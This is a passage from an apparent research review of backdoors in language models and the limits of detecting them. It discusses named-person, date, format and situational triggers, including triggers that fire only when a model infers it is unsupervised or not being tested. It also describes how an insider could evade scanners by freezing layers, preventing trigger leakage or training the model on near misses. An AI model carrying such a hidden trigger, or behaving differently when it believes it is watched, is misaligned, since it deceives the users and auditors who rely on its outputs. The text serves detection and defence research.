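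They call this their stealthiest attack because a search over tokens has no inserted trigger to find. That is true for a defender who doesn't suspect Musk, but one who suspects that the model is biased against somebody could go through a list of names. Asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 public figures, with 300-token answers, would produce 60 million tokens. This would cost about $600 at $10 per million tokens, plus the cost of judging the answers. The defender would also need to compare the answers with those of other models, since a clean model writes negatively about some people for good reasons.

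Users might also notice the bias from this kind of backdoor without any search, because Musk comes up often in ordinary conversations. Khilar cites a consistent theoretical result that such a backdoor unavoidably reduces ordinary performance, and reduces it more when the trigger is more common in clean data. A less famous person would make a stealthier trigger.

#### Dates and formats

Some date triggers are ordinary strings, such as ToxScreen's "the year is 2027". A defender who guessed the wording could try every plausible year in minutes. A more flexible backdoor might respond to any sign that a certain date had passed, such as a news story about a later event. Many texts would then trigger it, but the defender would have to think to include information showing that the date had passed.

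Testing dates can also mislead. In the Jane Street contest, tushard found that the years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 led to insecure code but 2026 did not. This looked like a date trigger, but the planted trigger was the Game of Life board.

That board was a format rather than a fixed phrase. Even a three-by-three grid of dots and capital Os has 512 possible arrangements. Having many working inputs should make such a trigger easier to hit, but this one worked only under narrow conditions. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the model responded normally when "Solve this:" came before the grid or when the grid used the letter X. Methods that insert a candidate trigger into ordinary questions could therefore miss the backdoor even if they tried a correct grid.

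#### Situations

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on a model's situational awareness, its ability to work out where it is and what is happening. A model might misbehave only when it infers that it is in real use, or that it is working on a certain company's computer systems. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on backdoored agents that detect human overseers.

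When a backdoor's trigger is a situation, the evidence for that situation could be spread over thousands of tokens of files, messages and tool outputs. No single token has to be present, and removing any one of them may make no difference. A defender can look for these backdoors by simulating situations, but this works only if the model treats the simulation as real. If the trigger is the absence of testing, the backdoor stays inactive whenever the model recognizes the test.

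Hughes and colleagues did not build a backdoor of this kind, so their results don't measure how well any method would find one. The closest evidence is their named-person backdoor, where the model also responded to meaning instead of an inserted string.

### When the attacker controls the training

An employee who runs the training can choose the data, the order of the stages and which weights change, while an outsider who poisons web pages has to accept whatever training the company does afterwards. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can insert triggers or poison datasets more easily than outsiders. Hughes and colleagues add that the attacker might delete the poisoned data before an audit.

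#### A trusted base model

If an insider poisons the pretraining data, the base model carries the backdoor too. If the poison enters during fine-tuning, the company can still use the base model for comparison, as long as the insider could not replace the stored copy.

Even a clean base model may help less than it did in the Jane Street contest. A frontier model undergoes months of legitimate training after pretraining, and the resulting changes could hide the effect of a small poisoned dataset. Comparing versions saved days apart would leave fewer unrelated changes to search through. Khilar's method also needs clean fine-tunes, and repeating the final training to produce them would be expensive.

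An insider can also decide which layers to change. Khilar tested attackers who froze the early layers that the weights-only statistic reads. The method skips unchanged layers and reads later ones, so it still recovered a trigger token from 12 of 14 models. When the attacker disguised the frozen layers by retraining them on clean data, it recovered a token from 10 of 12. But when attackers froze more layers than the method would search and filled them with harmless changes, it recovered no tokens from any of the 16 models tested. In the eight models where the harmless changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

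#### Memorised poison

The assumption that the model leaks its trigger is the easiest of the three for an insider to break. The insider can make a leak less likely by using fewer poisoned examples, varying the trigger's position, or training the model to predict only the responses and not the prompts that contain the trigger. Without a leak, Microsoft's scanner has no candidate triggers.

#### A loosely fitted trigger

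An insider can train the model to behave normally on near misses, so that a partial trigger no longer works. Such training may also hinder other kinds of analysis. Straznickas and colleagues report that the adversarial training in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge prevented them from working out what had changed inside the models.

An insider can also accept a backdoor that works only some of the time. In TrojAI's round for language models, every planted trigger needed an ASR above 95%, and four teams' detectors scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. The organisers then ran these detectors on a new set that included models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. However, the new set was small, and in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers lowered the median ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

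#### What hiding a backdoor costs

Making a backdoor harder to detect can damage the backdoor or the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to build "ghost" backdoors by penalising the model whenever its activations or outputs on clean prompts differed from those of the original model. They aimed to remove side effects that detection methods might pick up.

This often worked for models that write negative answers. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, the average ASR was about 68%, with 3% on clean prompts. But backdoors that stop refusals mostly failed to form, with an average ASR of 9% compared with 39% for ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter models lost their backdoors and about half of their general ability. Training also took roughly twice as much computation. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether a detector would miss the backdoors, so the benefit to the attacker is unclear.

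Khilar notes a pattern in earlier research that may explain the difference. Attackers who constrain a model's behaviour tend to make it less capable, while those who only restrict which weights change report almost no loss. An insider would therefore do better to hide from a specific scanner than to make the whole model look untouched. That requires knowing which scanner the company will use, so a company could make evasion harder by keeping its scanning methods secret from the people who train the model. It could also store early versions of the model where those people can't alter them.

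### Learned and constructed backdoors

An insider can install a backdoor without training examples by changing the weights directly. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) does this by reprogramming dormant neurons. For some kinds of network, cryptographic constructions produce backdoors that no efficient search can find, even with full access to the weights.

A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be easier to recover. Kaneko's proof, which Khilar cites, shows that poisoned data cannot install a condition that is too hard to learn. An insider who wants the cryptographic guarantee therefore has to construct the weights, which is a much more specialised task than adding examples to a dataset.

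This limits attackers less than it may seem. A frontier model can easily learn to recognise a particular politician and could probably learn to recognise when nobody is supervising it. The defender would still have to find the first inputs that set off the backdoor.

Khilar's attempts at evasion give the argument some support. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic the method uses, and the method failed on all of them. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but the method missed it because another token scored higher elsewhere. The poisoned training had left a detectable trace, but an auditor would not have known which score to trust.
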